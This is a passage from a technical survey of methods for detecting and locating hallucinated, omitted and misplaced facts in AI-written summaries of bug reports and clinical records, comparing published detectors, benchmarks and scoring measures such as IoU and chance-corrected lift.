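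The extractor produced no triples for a statement in which the error was the word "Norway", or for one with an invented claim about waiting times of more than six months, so the entailment model could not flag either error. Some of the triples it did produce were meaningless, such as (strategy, examined by, pill). The clause-by-clause check pointed to the planted errors much more reliably.

Chen and colleagues tested only one extractor, and a language model may miss less. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) prompts a language model to keep negations, uncertainty and conditions in the relation, as in (Drug A, reduces X when, taken with food). The cookie summary would similarly need (box, is unticked after, restart). That is almost the original clause, so the conversion achieves little for a summary already made of short clauses.

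### Finding the right passage

A checker that compares a piece with the wrong passage can give the wrong answer even with a perfect entailment model. For "the box is unticked after the restart", a search based on shared words might return "It should have stayed ticked". The entailment model could then report a contradiction, although the summary is right. The search is more likely to return the wrong passage when the report is long. Nirujan and colleagues had to filter comments, stack traces (lists of the function calls that led to a crash) and references to code changes out of the Mozilla reports.

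In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of evidence matters. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators marked the sentences in news articles that showed whether each claim was true. Qwen3-14B then judged the rumours as true or false.

| What the model received with the rumour | Macro-F1 |
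|---|---|
| All the evidence, no smaller claims | 0.564 |
| Smaller claims with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Smaller claims with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Smaller claims without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Smaller claims with Qwen's own verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |
| Smaller claims with Qwen's own verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |

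Splitting clearly helped only when each claim came with both its own evidence and a correct verdict. With correct verdicts but repeated evidence, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. The last two rows come from a smaller test set and are best compared with each other. In those rows, mistakes about the smaller claims lowered performance far more when the model had to find the relevant evidence itself. In practice, a checker has neither correct verdicts nor hand-picked evidence, so 0.627 is an upper limit for this set-up.

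If the source has sections too, a checker can use them to narrow the search. A filed bug report has a field for actual behaviour, so the checker can look there first when checking "the box is unticked after the restart" and avoid the sentence about what should have happened. It can also reword the claim to include the section's role, since "what actually happens is that the box is unticked" is harder to confuse with an expectation.

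Checking each part of a summary against only the matching field fails when users put information in the wrong field. Someone filing a bug report might write "check that the box is still ticked" as the last reproduction step and leave the expected behaviour blank. A checker that searched only the expected behaviour field would flag a correct summary. Checking a hospital summary against a single section of the record has the same problem.

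A sensible compromise is to search the matching field first, then the whole report before calling a claim unsupported. But the wider search can accept a misplaced claim. If the summary puts "the box stays ticked" under actual behaviour, the last step in the report looks like support, unless the claim being checked includes its role as actual behaviour.

### Pointing to the evidence in the source

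A developer who sees a flag on a sentence still has to find the part of the report that shows whether the sentence is correct. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, by Yamada and Arase, treats finding that part as a separate task and links every word of the output to a place in the input. As explained earlier, it does this by hiding part of the output and predicting it from the input.

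During training, the program replaces a hidden span s with two placeholder tokens, one for its start and one for its end. ModernBERT, a small model with 0.4 billion parameters, reads the input together with the incomplete output and produces a vector for each token. For every possible stretch of the input, from token i to token j, the program calculates

c(s, i, j) = sim(m₁, dᵢ) + sim(m₂, dⱼ)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the vectors of the two placeholders, dᵢ and dⱼ are the vectors of the input tokens, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The stretch with the highest c is the predicted evidence, and its c is the model's confidence.

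Training pushes the confidence above 1.4 for supported spans and below 0.8 for hallucinated ones. A span with a confidence of 1.1 adds 0.3 to the loss whether it is supported or hallucinated. The training data, from RAGTruth, doesn't mark the evidence for each word, so the model has to learn the links between words and evidence indirectly.

The finished detector replaces one token at a time with a single placeholder and marks the token as hallucinated if its confidence in that token is below 0.68. It therefore has to process the source again for every token in the summary, which is slow for long texts.

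The table compares it with three other methods on 900 answers and 900 news summaries, with scores calculated per character. LettuceDetect, the token classifier, uses the same base model in this comparison. OTAlign is an existing method for matching words between two sentences.

| Method | Answers: precision | Answers: recall | Answers: F1 | Summaries: precision | Summaries: recall | Summaries: F1 |
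|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence alignment | 0.409 | 0.827 | 0.548 | 0.428 | 0.380 | 0.403 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.669 | 0.621 | 0.644 | 0.602 | 0.355 | 0.446 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.450 | 0.356 | 0.398 | 0.641 | 0.379 | 0.476 |
| OTAlign | 0.089 | 0.453 | 0.149 | 0.045 | 0.348 | 0.079 |

The method has the highest recall on both tasks, but on summaries its lead over the fine-tuned Llama model is only 0.001. Its F1 is about 10 points lower than LettuceDetect's on answers and 4 points lower on summaries, but it shows the evidence.

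The model is much better at finding invented content than contradictions. Its recall was 76% to 83% for words with no basis in the input, but only 16% to 18% for words that contradict it. "Clear the cache" has no counterpart in the user's report, so its confidence should be low. But if the summary said the box was still ticked, "ticked" would closely match the user's own wording and could easily pass. In one real example, a summary said a pharmacists' association had "urged" certain laws, when the source said it opposed them. The model linked "urged" to the right word in the source with a confidence of 0.787, so it treated the claim as supported.

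To assess the links, one author rated 700 words from 70 outputs. The table shows the ratings for the model's first choice of evidence.

| Type of word | Exact evidence (3) | Relevant sentence (2) | Irrelevant (1) | Wrong verdict (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported (588) | 188 | 267 | 59 | 74 |
| No basis in the input (71) | 40 | 0 | 19 | 12 |
| Conflicts with the input (41) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 32 |

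For supported words, 77% of the links led at least to a relevant sentence, compared with 53% for OTAlign. That is accurate enough to help a reader verify a correct summary.

The ratings for hallucinated words are harder to interpret. When the input contained nothing relevant to an invented word, a link to a comma or a word like "the" counted as exact evidence, so some of the 40 top ratings show only that the model pointed to nothing in particular. For conflicting words, the scale may underrate the links, because a word automatically got 0 if the verdict was wrong. For example, "urged" would score 0 even though its link was correct. Five of the nine conflicting words that the model flagged had a useful link, but that sample is too small to draw a conclusion from.

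### Comparing names, numbers and dates by rule

When the source is a table or a record, a program can look up some facts directly. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, report on an early competition to automatically find errors in basketball game summaries that neural networks had written from tables of scores and player statistics. Annotators had marked the errors in 90 summaries, and four teams built systems to find them, using 60 summaries for training and 30 for testing. Checking a 300-word summary by hand took each of three annotators 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30 in total.

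| Team | Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laval University, with a person | Automatic highlights, then a human check | 0.841 | 0.879 |
| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra | Data turned into sentences, then a language model | 0.691 | 0.756 |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature | Rules for names and words, a classifier for numbers | 0.523 | 0.494 |
| Laval University, automatic part only | Table lookup and a classifier | 0.503 | 0.334 |
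| Eurecom | Database queries for each claim | 0.080 | 0.311 |

The best automatic system combined rules with a trained language model. Rules generated simple sentences from the table, the program picked the ones most similar to the sentence being checked, and the language model compared them with that sentence. The system found 78% of the wrong numbers and 75% of the wrong names, but only 51% of the other wrong words, such as "led" for a player who did not lead.

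None of the automatic systems found any errors of context. In one such error, a summary mentions a player who leads the Grizzlies and continues "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points", wrongly implying that Thomas was a teammate. Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. A checker that tests each sentence alone cannot detect this error.

Every automatic system missed the same 84 of the 622 errors in the test set. Only 27 of these were simple, such as a wrong name. Another 26 required comparing the two teams, and 14 were in phrases like "the only other Net to reach double figures", which can only be checked by looking at every player on the team. A bug report summary that calls something "the only setting affected" would pose the same problem.

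Even with the source table, it can be unclear which words in a summary are wrong. If a summary credits Lou Williams with another player's points, rebounds and assists, either the name is wrong or all three numbers are. Thomson and Reiter told annotators to choose the correction with the fewest changes. In one complicated sentence, however, two annotators marked seven errors and a third marked nine.

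Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, apply rules to hospital discharge summaries. Their program breaks both the summary and the patient's record into statements with four parts: an entity, an attribute, a value and a time. An example would be (creatinine, blood level, 1.2 mg/dL, day 2). It matches each statement in the summary to the most similar one in the record and applies a series of rules:

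- The values and units must agree, so a creatinine of 1.2 fails if the record says 2.1.
- One statement can't deny what the other asserts.
- Events must be in the same order.
- States that exclude each other, such as "intubated" and "breathing on room air", can't occur at the same time.
- Certain facts require others, so pneumonia requires antibiotics.

Another rule checks for important facts missing from the summary. The checker uses no large language model, but it relies on small pretrained models to match statements to parts of the record, so it can still compare a statement with the wrong part.

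On 3,786 statements from 104 patient records, the program was right 79.1% of the time. When it called a statement supported, it was right 89.0% of the time, and it caught 69.5% of the unsupported statements. Its overall accuracy was only about four percentage points higher than it would have been if it had called every statement supported, because about three quarters of them were. Based on the published figures, the program flagged about 1,160 statements as unsupported, but only about 660 of them were, so more than two in five flags were false alarms.

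Some of the rules could cause false alarms. A rule that pneumonia requires antibiotics would be wrong for viral pneumonia, for example, and two correct creatinine values from different days will seem to conflict if the program misreads a date. The published scores cover all the rules together, so they don't show which ones are reliable.

Similar rules would suit the version numbers, error codes and setting names in bug reports, where a single wrong character matters and an exact comparison is easy. But the four-part statements would need a fifth part naming the section each came from. In the cookie report, the actual behaviour is (box, state, unticked, after restart) and the expected behaviour is (box, state, ticked, after restart). Without the section, a rule that compares values would find a contradiction in every properly written bug report.

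## Missing and misplaced information

Checking each piece of a summary against its source can't show what the summary left out. To find the missing expectation in the cookie example, a detector has to list the facts from the user's report that the summary should include, then look for each one in the summary.

| Fact in the report | Section where it belongs | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| The user opened Settings | Steps to reproduce | Yes |
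| The user chose Privacy | Steps to reproduce | Yes |
| The user ticked "Delete cookies on close" | Steps to reproduce | Yes |
| The user restarted | Steps to reproduce | Yes |
| The box was then unticked | Actual behaviour | Yes |
| The box should have stayed ticked | Expected behaviour | No |

The last row shows the omission. This check can't find the addition, "Clear the cache", because it isn't in the report and so has no row.

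Whether "Not specified" is an error depends entirely on the report. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting structured data from documents, distinguishes a field that has a value, a field that is explicitly empty and a field that is absent from the output. The same distinction works for the expected behaviour section:

| Entry in the summary | The report states an expectation | The report states none |
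|---|---|---|
| An expectation | Correct if it matches | Hallucination |
| "Not specified" | Omission | Correct |
| No such heading | Omission | Formatting error |

An empty section shows where information may be missing, but a step missing from the middle of a list is harder to notice because the shorter list still reads well.

### Is an omission a hallucination?

Nirujan and colleagues count removals as a type of hallucination, which raises the hallucination rate in their pilot from 12.3% to over 60%. Williams and colleagues count omissions separately.

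The cookie omission is arguably a hallucination, because "Not specified" falsely implies that the user gave no expectation. A dropped step is different, because every remaining step can still be true.

Separate counts of missing and misplaced information are more useful in practice, because the two errors require different checks and corrections. A combined rate also does not show which of them a summariser makes.

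### When leaving something out is legitimate

A summary has to leave something out, and under a tight limit such as the pilot's 90 tokens, an omission may be due to the limit rather than the model. An omission detector therefore has to determine whether a missing fact was important enough to include.

Labeling omissions without considering how long a summary can be may produce implausibly high omission rates. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label the important source sentences that medical summaries failed to cover, with human-written summaries as a guide. For one set of hospital discharge summaries, the sources averaged 359 sentences and the generated summaries about 36. GPT-5 labeled 61% of the source sentences, or about 219 per document, as omissions. Hospital notes are repetitive, so one summary sentence can cover several source sentences, but 36 sentences could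 hardly have covered all 219. For radiology reports, which the summarizing model shortened much less, the rate was 9.3%.

The bug report template requires even a very short summary to state the expected behavior, but it doesn't determine which details can be cut from a long list of steps. One reasonable test is whether a developer could still reproduce the bug without those details.

### The bug report detector misses most removals

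The best classifier in the bug report study, Ministral-3B, is much weaker on removals than on the other two error types:

| Planted error | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| Removal | 0.831 | 0.383 |
| Reordering | 0.963 | 0.888 |

The classifier correctly identifies 95% of additions but only 38% of removals. The section scores fit this pattern. Actual behaviour has equal numbers of additions and removals, and the classifier's recall there is 0.656. If it flags the section for 95% of the additions, it does so for only about 36% of the removals. The same calculation gives about 40% for expected behaviour.

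Nirujan and colleagues examined all 163 test cases that the classifier got wrong, of which 86 were removals from actual or expected behaviour. They attributed 73 of the errors (44.8%) to missing or implicit information that was hard to notice, and classed another 20.2% as straightforward detection failures. Each other reason accounted for less than 7%.

The reasons are much less reliable than the counts of planted errors. Three of the researchers independently coded 30 of the cases, and their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several annotators, was only 0.200. They discussed and resolved their disagreements on those cases, but divided the other 133 among themselves. Other coders could easily have arrived at a figure other than 44.8%. The count of 86 removals doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, because the pipeline recorded which error it had planted.

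This weakness matters because omissions were the most common error in the pilot. The recalls above give an overall recall of about 69% for the mix of errors in the planted data, but about 50% for the pilot's mix, which had almost four omissions for every fabrication. The 50% figure is a rough estimate because the pilot's "incomplete" label may cover smaller gaps than the planted removals.

Medical studies also find that omissions are common. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patient records and reported missing information more often than hallucinations. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) tested how well a language model extracts fields from ultrasound reports. The model was right for 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers. Its errors were concentrated in text and category fields, where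 it often left information out, and the expected behaviour field is also free text.

### Checking a list of facts

General language models acting as judges have the same weakness. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes that differ by one planted error, which was a removed fact in 298 pairs and added or altered content in 202. They measured how often a judge scored the faulty note below the correct one, where guessing would give 0.5. Eight versions of the judge reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

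Telling the judges to check for completeness mostly made them flag more notes of every kind. The two versions that gave yes-or-no verdicts on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones.

A list of specific facts worked better than the open question of whether anything was missing. The main method has four steps:

1. A language model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note.
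2. Another model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the importance of the rest.
3. A judge decides, for each fact, whether the note contains it.
4. A program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

Judging each fact separately helps more than just listing the facts for the judge. A judge that gave one score for the whole note ordered 57.0% of the omission pairs correctly. Adding a fact list to its prompt raised this to 63.4%, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 78.6%.

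Averaging those verdicts would lose much of the benefit. Complete notes covered 95.3% of their facts on average, and notes with omissions covered 92.9%. The gap is small because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the average. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the faulty notes. The rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts.

The cookie summary has the same problem on a smaller scale. It covers five of six facts, or 83%, which may look acceptable. Scoring each section separately makes the omission obvious and shows where it is. The summary covers all four steps and the one fact about actual behaviour, but not the one fact about expected behaviour.

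Fox and colleagues compared the four-step method with a single prompt that tells a reasoning model to list the facts and check them itself:

| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Notes with critical omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fact checks | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

Both methods miss most omissions. The single prompt finds more than the separate checks do, at a tenth of the price, but it returns only a score. The separate checks identify the missing fact, which a developer would need to restore it.

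Coverage checks also do badly on additions. When the researchers used the share of facts covered as a score, it correctly ranked only 66% of the pairs with added or altered content. An invented fact doesn't reduce coverage, so a separate faithfulness check is also needed.

### Learning which facts matter

The fact-list method relies on a language model to grade importance. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a model on doctors' summaries of 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in the hospital notes a doctor's summary would reflect. For a new admission, this model picks the 100 sentences that seem most important, and a language model checks whether the generated summary covers them. The sentences it doesn't cover are possible omissions.

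Two doctors reviewed the ten highest-ranked possible omissions for each of 25 summaries. At least one doctor confirmed 56.4% of them as clinically meaningful, and both confirmed 28.4%. When a language model judged importance instead, these figures were 33.2% and 6.8%. The lower rates for both doctors show how often they disagreed about what a summary needs. The study didn't measure how many omissions the system missed, because the doctors would have had to read every record in full.

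The same idea could work for bug reports if researchers had users' original messages paired with the structured reports developers wrote from them. The paragraphs generated from BugsRepo wouldn't help, because they contain almost nothing that the structured reports leave out.

Bedi and colleagues addressed the opposite risk, that a detector misses too much. In their system, a judge scores each source sentence for importance and for how well the summary covers it, and the doctor sees any sentence that passes a threshold on both. They set the two thresholds together on labelled documents so that, with 95% confidence, the average share of omissions missed per document is at most 15%.

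The system found about 90% of the labelled omissions in all five datasets. To do so, it showed doctors 26% of the source sentences for radiology reports and 29% for consultations. For the three sets of longer documents, it showed 62% to 72%, which saves little reading. Much of this reading results from how the data was labelled. In the discharge summaries, 61% of the source is labelled as an omission, so no detector could find nearly all of the omissions without showing most of the record.

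*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests coverage without a judge. It changes one fact in the source and measures how much this lowers the probability that a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. If the cookie report were changed to say that the box should have been greyed out, a summary with "Expected behaviour: the box stays ticked" would become less likely, while one with "Not specified" should be affected much less. On 80 pairs of summaries, the method separated covered from omitted facts with an AUROC of 0.764 to 0.825. But rewording a fact without changing its meaning also shifts the probability. Correcting for this lowered the AUROC to between 0.591 and 0.624, not much better than chance.

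### Facts under the wrong heading

Coverage checks often miss the removal of a statement when the same fact appears elsewhere in the document. Fox and colleagues tested 57 pairs in which they had removed the main statement of a fact but left a second statement of it in the note. The separate fact checks flagged none of these notes, and the single prompt flagged four. In 55 of the full set of 61 such pairs, the remaining statement was under a different heading.

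One could argue that these notes aren't faulty, because a reader who goes through the whole note can still find the fact. That is a fair defence of a clinical note that mentions a finding in its assessment but not in its examination section. It fails for a bug report, where the heading determines what a sentence means. Suppose a summary swaps two entries:

| Section | Correct entry | Swapped entry |
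|---|---|---|
| Actual behaviour | The box is unticked | The box is ticked |
| Expected behaviour | The box is ticked | The box is unticked |

A summary that puts each state under the other's heading describes the opposite bug. A program that only checks whether both states appear in the summary misses this error, because nothing is missing or invented. Comparing each state together with its heading shows that both entries are wrong.

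*Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), a study of complaints about AI-written clinical notes, breaks misplacement down into simpler errors. Content in the wrong section is "leakage". If the correct section lacks that content, it has an omission; otherwise, the misplaced copy is redundant. For example, if a cookie summary puts "the box should stay ticked" among the steps and "Not specified" under expected behaviour, the steps section has leakage and the expected behaviour section has an omission. The classifier by Nirujan and colleagues has no error type for leakage.

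### Steps in the wrong order

The order of steps within a section also matters. Suppose a bug report says to open Settings, choose Privacy, tick the box and then restart. If the summary puts the restart first, a developer who follows it won't restart after ticking the box, so the bug won't appear, even though the summary contains every step and adds none.

To detect this, a program can number the steps in the report and check their order in the summary. Here the order becomes 4, 1, 2, 3. Of the six pairs of steps, the three that include the restart are reversed. The program must number the steps by when the user performed them, because users don't always describe them in that order. Someone might write "after a restart the box was unticked, although I had ticked it in Settings". Some changes of order are harmless, such as swapping two settings that don't affect each other.

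The classifier's recall of 0.888 on reordering is encouraging, but the pilot doesn't show how often real summaries have this error, because it has no label for wrong order.

### Whole records in the wrong place

Records with several levels give a model more wrong places to put a fact. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) isolates this problem with a task called JSONPlacement. A model receives a shuffled list of records and has to arrange them in JSON, a text format that stores data in nested, named containers. For example, a student's name and grade must go under the right class and school. The input contains every value and where it belongs, so the model doesn't have to interpret any text, and an ordinary program could do the task perfectly.

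Most tests used 48 records with four values each. The table gives results for one five-level structure. The first score ignores position, while the second requires each value to be in its correct place.

| Model | Values kept | Values in the right place | Perfect outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 86.0% | 53.1% | 0 of 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.6% | 83.5% | 0 of 24 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 95.8% | 66.5% | 0 of 24 |
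| Gemma 4 12B | 97.2% | 53.4% | 1 of 24 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7% | 99.6% | 20 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9% | 99.9% | 23 of 24 |

A check that ignores position would give Gemma 4 12B a score of 97%, although almost half of the values are missing from their correct places. The two largest models did well here, but each solved only 12 of 24 cases with a different five-level structure.

The errors are of two kinds. In a record-assignment error, the model puts a record in a valid but wrong place, such as a Class 1 student in Class 2. In a hierarchy-realization error, the containers are wrong, for example because the model closes one too early and writes the next school outside the list of schools. A misplaced record usually stays intact. The researchers could trace 80.8% of the misplaced values in an earlier set of outputs, and 98.6% of those had moved with the rest of their record. Checking for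 consistency within such a record would find nothing wrong.

They tested a repair for each kind of error. The first sorts the input records into the order of the desired output, so the model doesn't have to gather scattered records. The second has the model write a flat list in which each record includes its full path, such as school, class and student. A program can build the nested structure from this list. The table shows the combined results for three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on two structures, with 144 outputs for each condition.

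| Condition | Records in another valid place | Records outside the structure | Records omitted | Perfect outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 611 | 756 | 789 | 3 |
| Sorted input | 6 | 1,704 | 4 | 76 |
| Full paths | 530 | 25 | 451 | 13 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 144 |

Each repair nearly eliminates one kind of error and leaves the other, as the researchers predicted before generating the test cases. Together, the repairs also solved all 48 tasks built from real protein data.

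Forcing the model to produce valid JSON hardly helped, because the outputs with misplaced records were already valid JSON. A stricter grammar that enforced the nesting made every Ministral output correct. With Gemma, the same grammar led to missing rather than misplaced information, and 36 of 48 outputs lacked an entire top-level group. When the grammar also specified the number of groups, all 48 were correct.

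These results don't show how often models misplace facts when they extract them from prose. A bug report summary with three headings is also much simpler, and all six models put at least 97% of the values in the right place in a two-level structure. The risk is greater when one report describes several bugs, since a summary could attach the expected behaviour of one bug to the steps of another. Labelling each extracted fact with its bug and section, then sorting the facts before the model writes the summary, would apply both repairs if the labels are correct.

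## Measuring whether a detector points to the right place

Suppose a cookie summary contains only one error, the added step "clear the cache". One detector flags the steps section and another flags the actual behaviour section. Both correctly classify the summary as containing an error, so they get the same detection score, even though the second directs the developer to a section with no errors. A detector that only classifies the whole summary, without flagging any section, also gets that score.

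Localisation therefore needs its own score. That score has to account for chance, because a detector that marks large parts of a summary will often include the error by accident.

### How closely detection and localisation go together

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, planted factual errors in encyclopedia passages and answers to questions. They asked 14 language models whether each text contained an error and, if so, which words were wrong. The models had no source document, so they relied on what they already knew. These are some of the results for English:

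| Model | Verdict accuracy | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.730 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 0.429 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.0% | 0.380 |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.3% | 0.426 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 0.254 |

The two columns are on different scales. A coin toss would get half the verdicts right but would seldom pick out the right words, so some gap between the columns is normal. The models' ranking is more informative than the gap. Gemini is best on both measures, but GPT-5 mini marks errors about as well as GPT-5.4 despite a verdict score six points lower.

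That difference arises because GPT-5 mini often declined to give a verdict. The models could answer "uncertain" for half a point, and GPT-5 mini did so for 56% of the texts. Its verdicts on the rest were right about 84% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.4.

The peer review benchmark by Lin and colleagues shows more clearly that a detection score is at best a rough guide to localisation. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B both had a span-F1 of 0.49 for marking the approximate location of planted errors, but their F1 for deciding whether a review contained an error was 0.34 and 0.66 respectively. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B did well at both tasks, scoring 0.90 on each.

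### Exact matches, overlaps and shared characters

Exact span-F1 counts a match only when the detector's span has the same boundaries as the annotator's. Overlapping match is looser and requires only that the two spans share some text. Intersection over union (IoU) falls between the two in strictness. It is the number of characters that both the detector and the annotator marked, divided by the number that either marked. IoU is one of two official measures in Mu-SHROOM, a competition to find hallucinated words in 14 languages (*keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025).

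Suppose the annotator marked "clear the cache" in the 197-character cookie summary.

| What the detector marks | Exact match | Overlapping match | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "clear the cache" | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| "cache" | No | Yes | 0.33 |
| The whole steps section | No | Yes | 0.14 |
| The whole summary | No | Yes | 0.08 |

If any overlap counts as a match, a detector that marks everything gets full credit, even though its output doesn't help the developer find the error. Intersection over union (IoU) gives that detector a low score here because the error is short, but the score is higher when errors take up much of the text.

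The Mu-SHROOM organisers included a baseline that marks every character as hallucinated, as *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes. Its IoU equals the share of the text that is wrong. By Huang and Lane's count, annotators marked 32.6% of the words in the English Mu-SHROOM answers but only 3.0% in the RAGTruth summaries. The baseline would therefore score roughly 0.33 on the Mu-SHROOM answers and 0.03 on the RAGTruth summaries. An IoU of 0.35 would be poor on Mu-SHROOM but well above the baseline on RAGTruth.

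Human performance is a second reference point. *Mycelium* uses 154 English Mu-SHROOM answers, each marked by about eleven people. It treats one person's marks as if they came from a detector and scores them against the words that most of the others marked. On average, people scored 0.653 on character-overlap F1 and 0.561 on IoU, but only 0.288 on exact span-F1. A detector with an exact span-F1 of 0.29 on these answers would therefore match the majority's boundaries about as well as one person does.

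In 22% of the pairs of markings that differed, one person marked less than the other, such as "cache" instead of "clear the cache". *Mycelium* proposes a score that gives full credit when the detector's span lies inside the annotator's. This score has the opposite weakness to an overlapping match, because a detector can get full credit by selecting a single character of each error. In a test of this, the new score was 1.000 and the IoU was 0.031. The paper recommends reporting both kinds of score.

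### Subtracting the hits that come from luck

Many detectors divide a text into units, such as clauses or sentences, and rank them by how suspicious they look. The larger the units, the more likely a random choice is to contain the error. The cookie summary has seven clauses if "Not specified" counts as one:

| Unit | Number of units | Chance that a random unit contains "clear the cache" |
|---|---|---|
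| Clause | 7 | 14% |
| Section | 3 | 33% |
| Whole summary | 1 | 100% |

Chen and colleagues designed their medical benchmark, MedHal-Loc, to correct for this. They use four measures:

- Coverage is the share of texts in which at least one unit overlaps the error.
- Hit@1 is the share of texts in which the top-ranked unit overlaps it.
- The chance rate is the hit@1 that a random ranking would get. If a text has k units and m of them overlap the error, its chance rate is m/k, and the benchmark averages this over all texts.
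- Lift is hit@1 minus the chance rate.

If a detector ranks "clear the cache" first among the seven clauses, it has a hit@1 of 100% on this summary and a lift of 86 points. A detector that ranks the steps section first also has a hit@1 of 100%, but its lift is 67 points. A detector that treats the whole summary as a single unit always has a hit@1 of 100%, so its lift is 0.

Coverage sets an upper limit on hit@1, because a detector can't rank an error first if none of its units contains it.

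The overlap rule is lenient. A unit counts as a hit if it shares any word of at least four letters with the error, excluding common words, so a clause can score a hit just by repeating one such word. The rule also ignores numbers, so it couldn't score an error that consists only of a wrong version number, which is a serious gap for bug reports.

### Four detectors on 295 medical statements

Chen and colleagues had a language model plant one error in each of 300 medical statements. The errors were split equally among swapped names, altered relations, wrongly attributed mechanisms and fabrications, with no omissions. The team scored the 295 statements in which the error contained at least one word that the overlap rule could count.

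Three of the detectors rank units. The first runs an entailment model on each clause. SelfCheckGPT has a language model answer the same prompt several times and treats a sentence as suspicious if the other answers don't support it. AdaTriple, an earlier system by the same team, turns the statement into triples and checks each one.

| Detector | Unit | Coverage | Hit@1 | Chance | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
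| Entailment model | Clause | 99.7% | 62.0% | 41.7% | +20.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Sentence | 100% | 81.4% | 68.7% | +12.6 |
| AdaTriple | Triple | 59.3% | 39.3% | 36.0% | +3.3 |

SelfCheckGPT has by far the highest hit@1, but most of it is luck, because the statements are so short that a randomly chosen sentence contains the error more than two thirds of the time. The clause check has a lower hit@1 but a higher lift. AdaTriple's lift is only 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

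Lift is biased against detectors with a high chance rate, because they have less room to improve. SelfCheckGPT gained about 40% of the 31 points it could have gained over chance, while the clause check gained about 35% of a possible 58. On this measure, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does, SelfCheckGPT is slightly ahead. The results show that both detectors can locate planted errors, but they don't settle which does it better. The clause check still gives the reader less text to search.

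The fourth detector, FAVA, is a 7B model trained to mark wrong words. It doesn't rank the spans it marks, so Chen and colleagues counted a hit if any of them overlapped the error. It succeeded on 55.3% of the statements, compared with about 18.8% for random marking. This lift of 36.5 points is the largest, but it isn't strictly comparable with the others, because FAVA had about 1.3 spans per statement with which to hit the error, whereas the other detectors had to succeed with their first choice. FAVA was also much weaker on invented content, such as "clear the cache", where it succeeded only 33.3% of the time.

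### Why the triples failed

AdaTriple's coverage was 59.3%, so even with perfect ranking its hit@1 would have been lower than the clause check's 62.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage, rather than ranking, limited its score.

Their figures suggest that ranking was at least as large a problem as coverage. In statements where at least one triple overlapped the error, AdaTriple ranked an overlapping triple first 66% of the time (39.3 / 59.3), compared with 61% for a random choice (36.0 / 59.3). If its triples had covered every error but it had ranked them no better, its lift would have risen only from 3.3 to about 5.6 points. With its actual coverage and perfect ranking, the lift would have been 23.3 points.

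Chen and colleagues also tested detection on five medical datasets, where a version of AdaTriple came second of five detectors with an average F1 of 0.609, just behind SelfCheckGPT's 0.611. They take this as proof that a detector can be competent at detection and still fail to locate errors.

But AdaTriple's average F1 of 0.609 is weak evidence that it can detect faulty texts. HHEM, another detector in the comparison, scored exactly 0.667 on three of the datasets, which is what a detector gets by flagging every text when half of them are faulty. If those datasets are balanced, flagging everything would score higher on them than AdaTriple's average. AdaTriple was also close to chance on two of the three when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on the flagging threshold. Chance is 0.5 on a balanced dataset, and AdaTriple scored 0.672 on one but only 0.505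 and 0.516 on the others.

The comparison shows that a system can rank near the top on detection F1 even when its choice of location is hardly better than random. It doesn't show that a strong detector can have poor localisation. Three other detectors in the study, including HHEM, give only a verdict, so they can't locate anything, whatever their F1.

### Chance rates for sections

The same correction applies to bug reports. Nirujan and colleagues planted 3,800 errors: 1,600 in the steps, 1,200 in expected behaviour and 1,000 in actual behaviour. A program that always names the steps would be right for 42% of the faulty summaries without reading them. This is a better baseline than choosing among the three sections at random, which would be right 33% of the time.

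Knowing the error type hardly helps locate the error. All reorderings are in the steps, while additions and removals are both most common in expected behaviour. Guessing the most common part for each error type would be right 43% of the time.

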